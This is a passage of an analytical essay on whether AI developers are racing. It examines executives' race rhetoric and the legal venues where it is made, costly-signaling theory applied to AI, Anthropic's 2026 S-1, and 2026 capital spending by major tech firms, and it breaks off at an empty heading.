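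The two policies also reflect a real disagreement about AI. Denying China the chips makes sense if AGI is close and will give its first owner a lasting advantage. But if AI spreads gradually through the economy, as electricity did, the winner may be the country whose products everyone else uses. Several of Trump's officials and advisers doubt that AGI is near, so their preference for exports is consistent with their beliefs. The two camps therefore mean different things by a race, and counting everyone who says one is under way would combine claims that partly conflict.

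Appeals to the race are just as flexible outside chip policy. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, has found them in debates about antitrust law and data privacy, where companies wanted the government to leave them alone, and in debates about industrial policy, where companies wanted its support.

### What a false statement would cost

False claims are riskier to make in some venues than in others. An executive who makes one on a podcast usually risks little beyond embarrassment, although US securities fraud law can apply to a public statement that misleads investors about an important fact. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime, and a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution for perjury.

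The strictest venue for a company's claims is probably the registration statement, or S-1, which it files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. Investors can sue over a material error or omission in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The law restricts even the announcement of a filing. When Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft, it gave no price or number of shares and stated that the notice was not an offer to sell.

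| Venue | Main legal risk of a false statement | A claim about rivals made there |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast or broadcast interview | A fraud claim, if it misleads investors about an important fact | Altman, 2024: the United States has to lead in AI, because adversaries will use it (Abiri) |
| Comments to a federal agency | Prosecution, if the statement is knowingly false | OpenAI, 2025: the Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake the United States by 2030 (Abiri) |
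| Sworn testimony to Congress | Prosecution for perjury | Amodei, 2023: a pause would hand American power to adversaries (Abiri) |
| Securities filing | Suits by investors, who need not prove intent | Anthropic, 2026: safety measures could slow it relative to its competitors (Yeni Şafak) |

These penalties deter false statements about revenue, contracts and a company's own safety practices, but they hardly affect the claim that there is a race. The claim that the Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake the United States is an interpretation of someone else's intentions, and a prediction of what a pause would lead to is an opinion about the future. A prosecutor would struggle to prove either one false, so making the first three claims in the table under oath would carry little more legal risk than making them on a podcast.

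Liability can also make companies list more dangers than they otherwise would. Investors may sue over a serious risk that a company left out, whereas an extra paragraph costs almost nothing. Anthropic's S-1, published in October 2026, described risks on 93 of its 335 pages. Jay Ritter, an expert on initial public offerings (IPOs) at the University of Florida, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that such long lists are common. A warning about competitors in one of these lists is weak evidence of racing, since a company that was not racing would probably include one too.

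In his 2023 testimony to Congress, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of foreign adversaries who do not share American values. In the company's S-1, as journalists have reported it, the competitors are other companies. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic warned that its safety measures might cause its models to improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also warned that the cloud companies that supply its computing compete with it through their own models. China appears in NDTV Profit's summary as a threat to the supply of Taiwanese chips and as the sponsor of a hacking group.

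This contrast fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, that the actual race to AGI is mainly between US companies. But a prospectus has to describe threats to the business, so Anthropic would have focused on commercial rivals even if its executives worried more about China.

Anthropic's sentence about its safety measures is probably the most useful of its statements here. In it, the company acknowledges the trade-off in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where precautions lower a team's score, and it did so in a setting where an error could be expensive. The sentence does not show how many precautions the company has given up.

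In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the company as telling investors that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic sounded more like an ordinary business in the S-1 than it does elsewhere. But regulators and safety researchers can also read the S-1, so Anthropic could not use it to tell investors anything in private.

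Journalists and experts sometimes supply the word "race" themselves. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up. Because this is Hsu's description, an observer should not count it as a second statement by the company. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list its shares, so it may not publish a comparable document for some time.

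### Sincere speakers with something to gain

A claim can serve the speaker and still be true. If companies would talk about a race whether or not there was one, their talk is not evidence for or against one. Someone who decides that there is no race because lobbyists keep mentioning one reads too much into their words, just as someone who believes them outright does.

Some people who don't sell AI make a similar case. National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US think tank, argues that Americans would largely obey any AI regulations, while Communist Party members would ensure that nobody in China did. It adds that China is behind in advanced models and hardware, and so would gain if everyone else slowed down. But China could benefit from a slowdown without racing. The institute, like any think tank, has commitments of its own, though it presumably has less to gain from light regulation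 than an AI developer does.

The critics have interests as well. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has close links with Anthropic and funded two research organizations that appear to have influenced Biden's chip policy. The article discloses this and includes Anthropic and both organizations among those who spread the race narrative, so on that point, at least, it does not serve the funder's interest.

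Anthropic has also taken positions that cost it business. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article relaying Politico's reporting, reports that the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its tools be used in certain offensive operations. In the S-1, Anthropic warned that its public positions could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government procurement.

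A company that said only what its customers wanted to hear would have avoided this dispute, so the dispute makes it more likely that Anthropic means what it says about dangerous uses. It is weaker evidence for the company's claims about China, and may count slightly against them, because a company that put beating China above everything else would have had a reason to give the Pentagon what it asked for.

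Transformer acknowledges that some speakers are no doubt true believers, and adds that many influential people in Silicon Valley and Washington now treat the race as a fact. Rendall and colleagues point out that talk of a race, once widely believed, could push China into racing even if China is not racing now. A claim that began as an exaggeration could therefore come to be sincerely held and later become true.

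Studies of speeches and hearings can establish who said what, to whom, and which policy the speaker wanted, but not whether the speaker believed it. Leach gives representative examples of each theme but does not report how often it occurred. Leach also set out to look for ideas that the industry had shaped, so finding them is less surprising. Better counting would help show how common each theme was, but it would not reveal motives. If executives mentioned China twice as often while a bill was pending, that would show that they timed the argument, but honest people also raise an argument when it matters most.

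Private documents are somewhat more revealing. Abiri cites the talking points that Zuckerberg prepared for his 2018 testimony, in which he planned to call US technology companies a key asset for America and to warn that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. The notes show that he prepared the argument in advance as a defense against a breakup of his company, but not that he doubted it. Evidence of doubt would be something like an internal message in which an executive dismissed the Chinese threat while the company was warning senators about it, and none of the cases above includes one.

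## What makes a costly action informative

A company can claim to be in a race whether or not it is, so observers often look at what it pays for. An action reveals a sender's type only if senders of another type would have been less likely to take it. Even an expensive action can therefore be uninformative, as the donations to the super PAC Leading the Future were.

### Spence's condition

The economist Michael Spence worked this out in 1973 for the job market. In his model, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and an employer cannot tell them apart. Workers can buy education, which in the model does not make them more productive. An amount *y* of education costs a less productive worker *y* but a more productive worker only *y*/2, because more productive workers find studying easier. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everybody else.

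Getting the education leaves a less productive worker with 2 − *y*\*, which is worse than the 1 they would get without it if *y*\* is above 1, and a more productive worker with 2 − *y*\*/2, which is better than 1 if *y*\* is below 2. Only the more productive workers therefore gain from the education when the requirement is between 1 and 2. At 1.5, it would leave a less productive worker with 0.5 instead of 1, and a more productive one with 1.25.

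If the required education cost everyone the same, both types would pay 0.9 for it to earn 1 more, and neither would pay 1.1. No price would attract only the productive workers, so the employer could learn nothing from who had studied. The signal in Spence's model depends on the difference in cost between the types.

The types can also differ in what they gain. Suppose a data center costs any firm 40. A racing firm values it at 60 whether demand for AI services is strong or weak, because it wants to get ahead of a rival. An ordinary firm values it at 50 when demand is strong and 30 when demand is weak. As before, the observer starts with a 25% probability that the firm is racing.

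| Demand | Racing firm's net gain | Ordinary firm's net gain | Who builds | Probability of racing if the firm builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60 − 40 = 20 | 50 − 40 = 10 | Both types | 25% |
| Weak | 60 − 40 = 20 | 30 − 40 = −10 | Only the racing firm | 100% |

When demand is strong, racing and ordinary firms both build, so the observer learns nothing. When demand is weak, only a racing firm builds, so the same building at the same price shows that the firm is racing. An observer who thinks there is an 80% chance that demand is strong learns little from seeing a firm build. They would expect an ordinary firm to build 80% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.25 and raises the probability of racing only to 29%.

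A higher price would make building more informative only within a narrow range. With strong demand, a data center that cost between 50 and 60 would separate the types, but at 45 both would build and at 70 neither would. Multiplying every number in the example by ten would make the construction look more dramatic, but the observer would learn no more from it.

The observer's task would be harder in practice than in this example. An ordinary firm that wrongly expects a boom will also build in a weak market, so the observer needs to know what the firm believed about demand when it decided. A firm might also put a high value on beating its rival without giving up any safety to do so. Even in a weak market, construction would therefore show only that the firm would pay extra to get ahead, not whether it would also drop precautions, which is what race intensity measures.

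### Tying hands and sinking costs

Political scientists use the same reasoning to ask when one state should believe another's threats. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared two ways leaders can make a threat credible. They can tie their hands by making it costly to back down later, for instance by threatening war in public so that voters will punish them for retreating. They can also sink costs by spending money up front, for instance to mobilize troops. Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling's work in the 1950s. According to Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, earlier writers had often confused commitment, which changes what the sender will want to do, with signaling, which can reveal what the sender already wants, and Fearon's contribution was to separate the two.

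Suppose a developer considers promising not to release a model until outside testers have finished with it. The promise would bring in business worth 8. Releasing the model early is worth 20 to a racing developer and 5 to an ordinary one, and either would lose 10 in reputation by breaking the promise.

The ordinary developer promises and waits, because this brings in 8 and releasing early without a promise would bring in only 5. The racing developer makes no promise and releases early, which brings in 20. Promising and then releasing early would bring in only 8 + 20 − 10 = 18, where 10 is the penalty for breaking the promise. Customers can therefore tell the two types apart by whether they promise. If the penalty were only 6, the racing developer would get 22 by making the promise and breaking it. Both types would then promise, and customers couldn't tell them apart until the day of the release.

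Unlike a penalty for breaking the promise, a sunk cost would not distinguish the two types of developer here. Suppose there is no such penalty, but making the promise requires a certificate with a fixed fee. After paying the fee, both types would release early because nothing would stop them. Both would buy the certificate if the fee were below 8 and neither would if it were above 8, because the customers' goodwill it buys is worth the same to both. The spending in the data-center example is also sunk, but it is informative because the racing firm gets more for its money.

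In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They also do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does. Tying hands could also raise the risk in an AI race. If a chief executive tells investors that the company will have the best model by spring, and would lose the job if it doesn't, the statement gives the executive a reason to cut testing short in March. Some signals therefore add to the race intensity that observers are trying to measure.

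### Four kinds of cost

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that Fearon's two mechanisms differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the amount depends on what the sender later does. Combining these two properties gives four possible mechanisms. CSET, a technology-policy research center at Georgetown University, applied this scheme to AI in its brief *Decoding Intentions*.

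| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct on the cost | AI example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | None | Accounting tools for the use of AI chips in data centers |
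| Reducible costs | At once | The sender recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Investments in more interpretable AI models |

Quek illustrates installment costs with an American nuclear base in an allied country. Building the base is a sunk cost, and guarding and staffing it for decades afterwards is an installment cost. Quek estimates the upkeep of one base in Europe at about $260 million a year. A state may later stop paying unless leaving would cost more than staying, so an installment cost sometimes needs a tied hand to make it credible.

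Reducible costs are less intuitive. A government that builds bomb shelters pays for them now but will lose fewer people if it goes to war. This makes its threat to fight more believable, even if the shelters don't improve its chance of winning. Quek compares this to someone who threatens to move out after a quarrel and has already packed. CSET's example might work in a similar way. A developer that has promised to inspect its models before release would recover some of its investment in interpretability only if it did the inspections, because interpretable models are cheaper to inspect.

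CSET describes costly signals in general as ones whose senders bear a cost if they back down. That description fits tying hands and reducible costs, but senders bear sunk and installment costs whether or not they back down. Some of CSET's examples also need care when the question is which developer is racing. For instance, it lists licensing requirements for AI algorithms under sunk costs. If the law requires every developer to get a license, the requirement may reveal something about the government that imposed it, but compliance reveals nothing about any individual developer.

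Real actions usually mix several of these costs. Fearon thought there were few pure examples of sinking costs, since mobilizing troops also makes victory more likely. The data center in the worked example comes close to a reducible cost. The firm pays 40 at once and gets back 60 if it goes on to race, while an ordinary firm in a weak market gets back only 30. Electricity and staff would be installment costs, and a long power contract with a penalty for leaving early would tie the firm's hands.

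Quek also distinguishes an announcement from the construction that follows. When the United States announces a new base, it has not yet spent anything on building it, so the sunk-cost signal comes only with construction. Likewise, a company that announces a data center has so far sunk little money into it, unless it has signed contracts that would be expensive to exit.

Quek tested how people react to the four kinds of cost in survey experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read about a country that threatens war over a piece of territory, and rated how likely it was to carry out the threat. Quek randomly varied the kind of cost and its size, which was 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. With sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a cost of 10 made the threat more credible than a cost of 0, but a cost of 2 did not. With reducible costs, credibility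 rose with each increase in cost.

The respondents knew how much the threat had cost but not what the territory was worth to the country. The experiments therefore show that large costs impress people, but not that people are right to be impressed. The effect is some reason to worry about how the public reads large AI budgets. In an earlier experiment by Quek, which used games instead of survey questions, players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, so the signal was useful evidence. Their opponents seem to have ignored it, since they backed down equally often with or without it.

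### Signals and indices

An observer can also look for evidence that nobody produced for an audience. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* describes a distinction that the political scientist Robert Jervis drew in a 1970 book between signals, which an actor can produce "on the cheap", and indices, which are "too costly or too integral to the actor's fundamental make-up to fake". Snyder equates the pair with cheap talk and costly signals. But a costly action can still be meant to persuade, so the word "index" is more useful if it is kept for evidence that is tied to the hidden characteristic and that nobody produced to persuade anyone.

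Suppose a developer's internal calendar sets aside six weeks for safety tests. A rival announces a launch, and the next day a manager cuts the tests to two weeks, citing the launch. The manager did not write the entry for outsiders. It also directly records a reduction in safety testing because of a rival, so an observer doesn't have to infer race intensity from indirect evidence such as a budget.

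An audience makes an action less informative because it gives other types a reason to copy the action. In the data center example with weak demand, suppose that investors would add 15 to the value of a firm they were sure was racing, and proportionally less if they were unsure. If only racing firms built, an ordinary firm could gain 15 from investors by building too, which would more than cover its loss of 10 on the data center. But if every ordinary firm built, investors would return to their original 25% probability that a firm was racing and add only 3.75, which would not cover the loss.

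The result lies between these extremes. Ordinary firms are indifferent when investors add exactly 10, which requires a probability of racing of 10/15, or two-thirds. Investors arrive at that probability if one ordinary firm in six builds:

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 1/6) = 2/3.

The data center's cost and the racing firms' behavior haven't changed, but some non-racing firms now build one to look like racers. Construction therefore raises the probability that a firm is racing to 67% instead of 100%.

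Military analysts have long looked for preparations that a state makes for its own use. Carl Spaatz, a chief of staff of the US Air Force, argued that whether the Soviet Union was building shelters for its civilians could be one of the most significant indicators of its intentions. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, Soviet military intelligence reported that the United States had ordered hospitals to prepare for casualties. Quek lists this report among the key intelligence Nikita Khrushchev received right before he wrote to propose a settlement, and counts the order as a reducible-cost signal. But if the Americans gave the order only because they expected wounded soldiers, it was an index, and Khrushchev had even more reason to take it seriously.

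Even an action with no intended audience is informative only if its likelihood ratio differs from 1. CSET points out that not all signals are intentional, but a company that quietly renews its office lease reveals nothing about a race. An index can also become unreliable once developers know that outsiders track it. If outside analysts start to count the weeks developers schedule for testing, a developer can keep six weeks in the calendar and run fewer tests.

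Observers may prefer worse evidence. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* argues that policymakers sometimes ignore costly signals and pay more attention to information that is less costly but more vivid, such as a personal impression. A chief executive's remark about a rival is more vivid than an internal calendar, so observers may give it more weight.

### When the stakes or the sender change

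So far, the gains and the sender's type have been treated as fixed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why both could change with very powerful AI. The paper examines how the United States could convince rival states that it would not use such AI to threaten their survival. Rivals that aren't convinced might attack first. The paper is about reassuring other governments rather than judging companies, but both problems it describes also affect anyone trying to read an AI race.

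Patell and Guest call one of them the power shift problem. A cost that restrains a state today may look trivial once AI has made that state much richer and more powerful. In the earlier example, the ordinary developer keeps its promise only while an early release is worth less than the reputational penalty of 10. If the next model could do most of the company's research, an early release might be worth 500, and the ordinary developer would break its promise too. So even if the promise is good evidence of how the developer will treat this year's model, it could be nearly worthless as evidence of how it would treat superintelligence.

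Sunk costs work even worse as signals in their setting. A restrained state and an aggressive one both want to avoid an attack, but the aggressive state also wants to survive long enough to dominate the others. If avoiding an attack is worth 50 to the restrained state and 150 to the aggressive one, both would pay a sunk cost of 40 to look restrained, but only the aggressive state would pay 100. This is the reverse of Spence's condition, which requires the restrained state to be willing to pay more.

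Something similar could happen with companies. Strict regulation would probably hurt a racing developer more than a careful one, so the racing developer might pay more for a safety institute that keeps regulators away. This is a reason to read costly displays of restraint differently from costly displays of eagerness. A racing developer will outspend others on things that help it race, but it may also outspend them on looking safe. Restraint is more convincing when it requires giving up something a racing developer values more than others do, such as time.

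Patell and Guest consider some remedies. A state could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its commitment, which would be a reducible cost, though the assets might have to be enormous. It could also try to make the harmful action impossible, for example by building only AI systems that refuse to help with it. Outsiders would then have to verify both that the known systems refuse and that no secret ones exist. Patell and Guest doubt any single measure would be enough, but think several together might be. They also note that rivals are unsure whether AI can deliver such dominance, and a rival with real doubts needs less reassurance.

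The type shift problem is that the sender's type may change after sending a signal. Standard signaling models assume a fixed type, but governments replace their staff, and people who gain power may come to want different things. Suppose an action proves that a company is racing, and that each year the company has a 20% chance of changing type, in either direction. The probability that it is still racing is 80% after one year, 68% after two and 61% after three.

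Companies' types may be even less stable than this suggests. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, race intensity depends on how far ahead the leader is, so it can jump when a rival releases a better AI system, even if the leader's staff and values stay the same. Repeated observation helps, as Patell and Guest point out about diplomacy, where regular contact can provide fresh evidence that a state's aims haven't changed.

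### Five questions to put to an indicator

An observer can test any indicator with five questions. The example of a data center in a weak market, where normally only a racing firm would build, shows how much the answers matter.

1. Would a non-racer do it too? The observer needs an estimate of how often ordinary firms take the same action under the same conditions, including the state of demand. Without that estimate, a large budget or a dramatic announcement has no likelihood ratio at all.

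2. Can the sender reverse it? If an ordinary firm could resell the data center for 38, posing as a racer would cost it 2 instead of 10, and a small reward from investors would be enough to tempt it. A pledge that a company can quietly rewrite is similarly cheap.

3. Can outsiders verify it? They can check from satellite pictures whether a building exists, but not what its computers are doing. If they can verify only part of a claim, they should treat the rest as talk.

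4. Who bears the cost? If a government subsidy covers 15 of the 40, the ordinary firm pays 25 for something worth 30 to it, and so it builds even when demand is weak. The total price is the same, but the action no longer separates the types.

5. Who was meant to see it? If the intended audience would reward a racer, as the investors did in the example, some firms will act like racers to get the reward. If the audience would punish one, as a regulator might, some racers will hide what they are doing.

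## Capital spending on AI computing

Capital spending, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets, which for AI are mainly chips, data centers and power. Companies publish it every quarter, and outsiders can check it far more easily than a remark about a rival. But people use "spending" both for chips that are already running and for a plan that a president announces at the White House, which a company can easily abandon.

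### From announcement to running capacity

The table orders evidence of spending by how hard it is to take back.

| Evidence | What a company loses by backing out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Press announcement | Some embarrassment | The $500 billion Stargate project, January 2025 |
| Letter of intent | The partner's goodwill | Nvidia and OpenAI's 10 gigawatts, September 2025 |
| Yearly guidance | Investors' trust in its next forecast | Alphabet's $195–205 billion for 2026 |
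| Signed purchase commitment | Whatever the contract charges for cancellation | Alphabet's $924 billion at the end of September 2026 |
| Cash paid | The price, minus what it can get by reselling | Amazon's $75.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Capacity running | The same, plus the customers who use it | Two buildings in Abilene, Texas, by March 2026 |

The lower rows are more convincing, but they reflect older decisions. A data center that opens this month shows what the company believed when it ordered the building, possibly years ago. Purchase commitments are probably the best compromise because they cover future spending and cost money to cancel, though outsiders usually can't see the cancellation terms.

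Guidance can mislead even when a company's plans have not changed. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 after forecasting $50 billion, the Taiwanese news site udn (2026) reports. The company's vice president of investor relations said that some computing capacity from other firms had arrived late and that the overall plan was the same. In July, Google's parent company, Alphabet, raised its guidance for the year. Its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, gave faster delivery of capacity as one reason, according to a Reuters report relayed in Investor.bg's *Целта на Alphabet за разходи за 205 млрд. долара подхрани опасенията* (2026). Part of the apparent slowdown at Microsoft and speedup at Alphabet therefore came from suppliers' schedules.

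### What became of Stargate

In January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank to build AI data centers. More than a year later the joint venture had no staff and was not developing any sites, according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* (2026), which cites three people who spoke to The Information. The partners had argued about who was responsible for what. OpenAI then tried to build data centers on its own, but lenders would not back multibillion-dollar projects for a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model.

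OpenAI went back to its partners and made a separate deal with each. In July 2025 it agreed with Oracle on 4.5 gigawatts of capacity at several American sites. (One gigawatt can power roughly 750,000 American homes.) In October builders broke ground on a one-gigawatt campus in Milam County, Texas, which SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, was to own and lease to OpenAI. OpenAI had wanted commitments for 10 gigawatts from Oracle and SoftBank by the end of 2025, but it missed that target.

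By March 2026, two of the eight buildings at the main Stargate campus in Abilene were in use, and Oracle said it had finished leasing the 4.5 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a lease for another 600 megawatts next to the campus after long negotiations over financing. Reuters' sources said other Stargate sites would provide that capacity instead, so the dropped lease probably didn't mean the companies were scaling back.

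By February 2026, The Decoder reports, the letter of intent between Nvidia and OpenAI was not going ahead as the companies had announced it. In July Nvidia was reportedly considering a loan backstop instead, described in SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026). In August it settled on narrower support. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, reports a guarantee for a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio, about half of the planned campus, and an investment of $1.5 billion in SB Energy. On the same day Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, put what is apparently the same campus at 10 gigawatts rather than 8.

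For at least a year, actual spending fell far short of the announced $500 billion, though OpenAI did end up with several gigawatts under contract. OpenAI tried to build more but could not borrow the money, so the gap between its announcements and its contracts partly reflects its lenders' caution and is weak evidence of how much it wanted to build.

### Spending in the third quarter of 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $207 billion in the quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures cited by Finance.ua. In the table, free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital spending.

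| Company | Capex, third quarter 2026 | A year earlier | Free cash flow | Shares after the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | $34.2 billion | −$33.5 billion | Down about 7% |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | about $24 billion | −$9.1 billion | Down 12–13% |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $35 billion | $18.6 billion | Up about 4% |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | about $20 billion | −$2.1 billion | Up almost 6% |

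Meta's spending and cash flow for 2026 come from its October results (Meta, 2026), and Alphabet's come from IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Amazon's year-earlier spending comes from CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025). Microsoft's year-earlier spending is calculated from its reported growth of 30%, and Meta's is the remainder of the $113 billion after subtracting the other companies' spending.

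The cash outflows are recent. In its second-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported free cash flow of −$7.6 billion for the twelve months to the end of June. Its third-quarter release (Amazon, 2026) put the twelve-month figure at −$42.4 billion three months later, compared with an inflow of $14.8 billion a year earlier. Meta's free cash flow was negative for the first time since it went public in 2012. Part of Alphabet's outflow went to a $5.2 billion European fine and to stocks of the AI chips it sells, which had little to do with new data centers.

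At the end of June, Alphabet had committed to buy $811 billion of goods and services, nearly $500 billion more than three months earlier. Investor.bg's *Ангажиментите на Alphabet за бъдещи разходи растат до 811 млрд. долара* (2026), citing Bloomberg, adds that about $200.7 billion of this was short-term. By the end of September the total was $924 billion, plus $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not started, according to udn. The $924 billion equals more than four years of capex at this year's rate. But it also covers electricity, inventory and content licenses, so it overstates what Alphabet has committed to AI computing.

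Press totals differ partly because they cover different companies. In April, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard (2026) put the four companies' plans for 2026 at up to $725 billion. *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026), an analysis on a German investor site, adds up the midpoints of later forecasts and gets $730 billion. The Financial Times gives a total of up to $740 billion. An August Barron's article in Mint (2026) includes Oracle and gives $330 billion for the first half of the year and analysts' estimate of $469 billion for the second, which add up to $799 billion.

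For the latest quarter, PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) also includes Oracle and reports $230.4 billion, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. The year-earlier figure is lower than the Financial Times total, even though it covers one more company. PYMNTS counts purchases of property and equipment in securities filings, while the Financial Times probably also includes equipment that Microsoft acquired through finance leases, which spread the payment over several years. The choice of measure also affects the growth rate, which is 83% on the Financial Times count and 118% on PYMNTS's.

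### Customer demand

The companies mostly attribute the spending to demand. Ashkenazi told analysts in July that demand still exceeded Alphabet's investments. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said of the company's new capacity on an October call that "customers are gobbling it up". An executive who wants shareholders to accept a cash outflow would say this whether or not it were true, but revenue and signed orders are harder to fake.

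| Company | Growth in capex | Growth in cloud revenue | Signed orders not yet delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 120% | 39% | $578 billion, more than double a year earlier |
| Alphabet | about 115% | 103% | about $560 billion |
| Microsoft | 30% | 48% | up 73% among business customers |
| Meta | about 75% | No cloud business | None from a cloud business |

Amazon's spending grew three times as fast as its cloud revenue but roughly in line with its orders, which makes sense if it is building for customers who have signed but not yet paid. At Microsoft, orders grew much faster than spending, and late deliveries explain some of the gap. Demand is therefore a fairly good explanation for both companies' spending, though Amazon's capital spending also pays for robots and satellites.

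It fits Alphabet less well. In April its cloud business had more than $460 billion of signed orders, up about $100 billion in six months. Alphabet's purchase commitments rose by about $600 billion over the same period. Some of what it buys will run its own products, and a supplier has to buy equipment before earning anything from it. Even so, Alphabet seems to have committed well ahead of what its customers have promised to buy.

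Meta sells no cloud computing, so outside customers have not ordered most of what it builds. In its own release, Meta reports that AI already brings in more advertising revenue, but that the investments in its superintelligence laboratory "will take longer to generate returns". Demand therefore explains the spending on advertising, but not yet the spending on the laboratory.

Demand from outside customers may also reflect a race among those customers. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School and former chief economist of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told Barron's that the spending is not especially risky, because OpenAI and Anthropic have growing revenue and are customers of the companies that build the data centers. But if OpenAI rents computing to stay ahead of Anthropic, that rivalry appears as ordinary demand in the accounts of the company it rents from. Oracle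 has the largest order backlog, about $664 billion, and much of it depends on a few AI customers such as OpenAI and Meta.

Orders from ordinary businesses are better evidence of demand for AI itself. Between May and July 2026, PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at American companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. None planned to cut their AI budgets, and 73% expected to raise them over the next year. These executives had little to gain by exaggerating, though they could easily change their budget plans.

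### Building before a rival does

A company may also build early to keep a rival out. Suppose a data center costs 100 and brings in 150 if a firm has the market to itself, but only 70 if two firms share it. Building before the demand arrives costs an extra 20. A firm with no rival would wait and earn 50. If a rival is about to build, the firm does better to build first, because the rival would then lose 30 by building and so would stay out. The firm earns 150 − 100 − 20 = 30, whereas it would earn nothing if it waited and the rival built first.

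Building early deters a rival only if the early builder cannot easily leave. If it could resell the data center for 90, it would sell rather than stay and earn 70 in a shared market. The rival would foresee this and enter, and the early builder would lose 30. A firm that wants to deter rivals should prefer contracts that are expensive to cancel and make sure its rivals know about them. If a firm is building only to meet demand, it would rather keep the option to stop.

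Alphabet's $924 billion of commitments looks large enough and binding enough to deter rivals. But Alphabet may have had no choice, since a supplier with more orders than it can fill can insist on long contracts. And when chips are scarce, an early order leaves fewer for rivals even if the buyer only wants to serve its own customers.

The strongest evidence against deterrence, at least among AI developers, is that several of these companies rent computing to their competitors. SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI and lets Google and Anthropic use its data centers, according to *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht*. Amazon develops its own models and lists OpenAI and Meta among the customers that recently signed cloud agreements. A company whose main aim was to keep other developers behind would not supply them, though it might still want to keep other companies that rent out computing from entering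 the market.

In the example, rivalry wastes 20 on a building that stands idle for a while. This is racing in the sense of responding to a rival, but it does not reduce safety.

### Herding, supplier finance and prices

Managers may copy each other because a chief executive who alone holds back and misses a boom might lose the job, while one who overbuilds along with everyone else won't look especially foolish. In the Barron's analysis, analysts' forecasts of capex for the 2027 fiscal year had risen by an average of 183% across five companies, compared with an average revision of 33% over the past decade. Each company's upward revision was its largest in at least ten years. Copying could explain why all five rose together, but so could a jump in demand across all five companies.

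Mark Zuckerberg told analysts in April that Meta had no "very precise plan" for how each AI product would develop. A manager who spends because others do would be as likely to say this as one who is exploring a new technology.

Some of the money comes from firms that sell the equipment, as with Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio. Finance.ua also reports that Meta plans to issue securities worth $95 billion with support from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. When Meta considered taking over the space that OpenAI had given up at Abilene, Nvidia reportedly helped the talks so that the site would use its chips rather than AMD's. When a supplier carries more of the risk, a new data center reveals more about the supplier's wish to sell chips and less about the company it was built for.

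A cloud company can also fund its own customers. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, which buys computing from it. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from its Anthropic investments. Orders from a customer that the seller partly funds are weaker evidence of demand than orders from a bank or a hospital.

Higher prices account for another part of the increase. Meta raised its forecast in April to as much as $145 billion, partly because component prices were rising. If the same equipment cost 20% more than a year ago, the 83% rise in spending would buy only about 53% more of it.

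### How investors reacted

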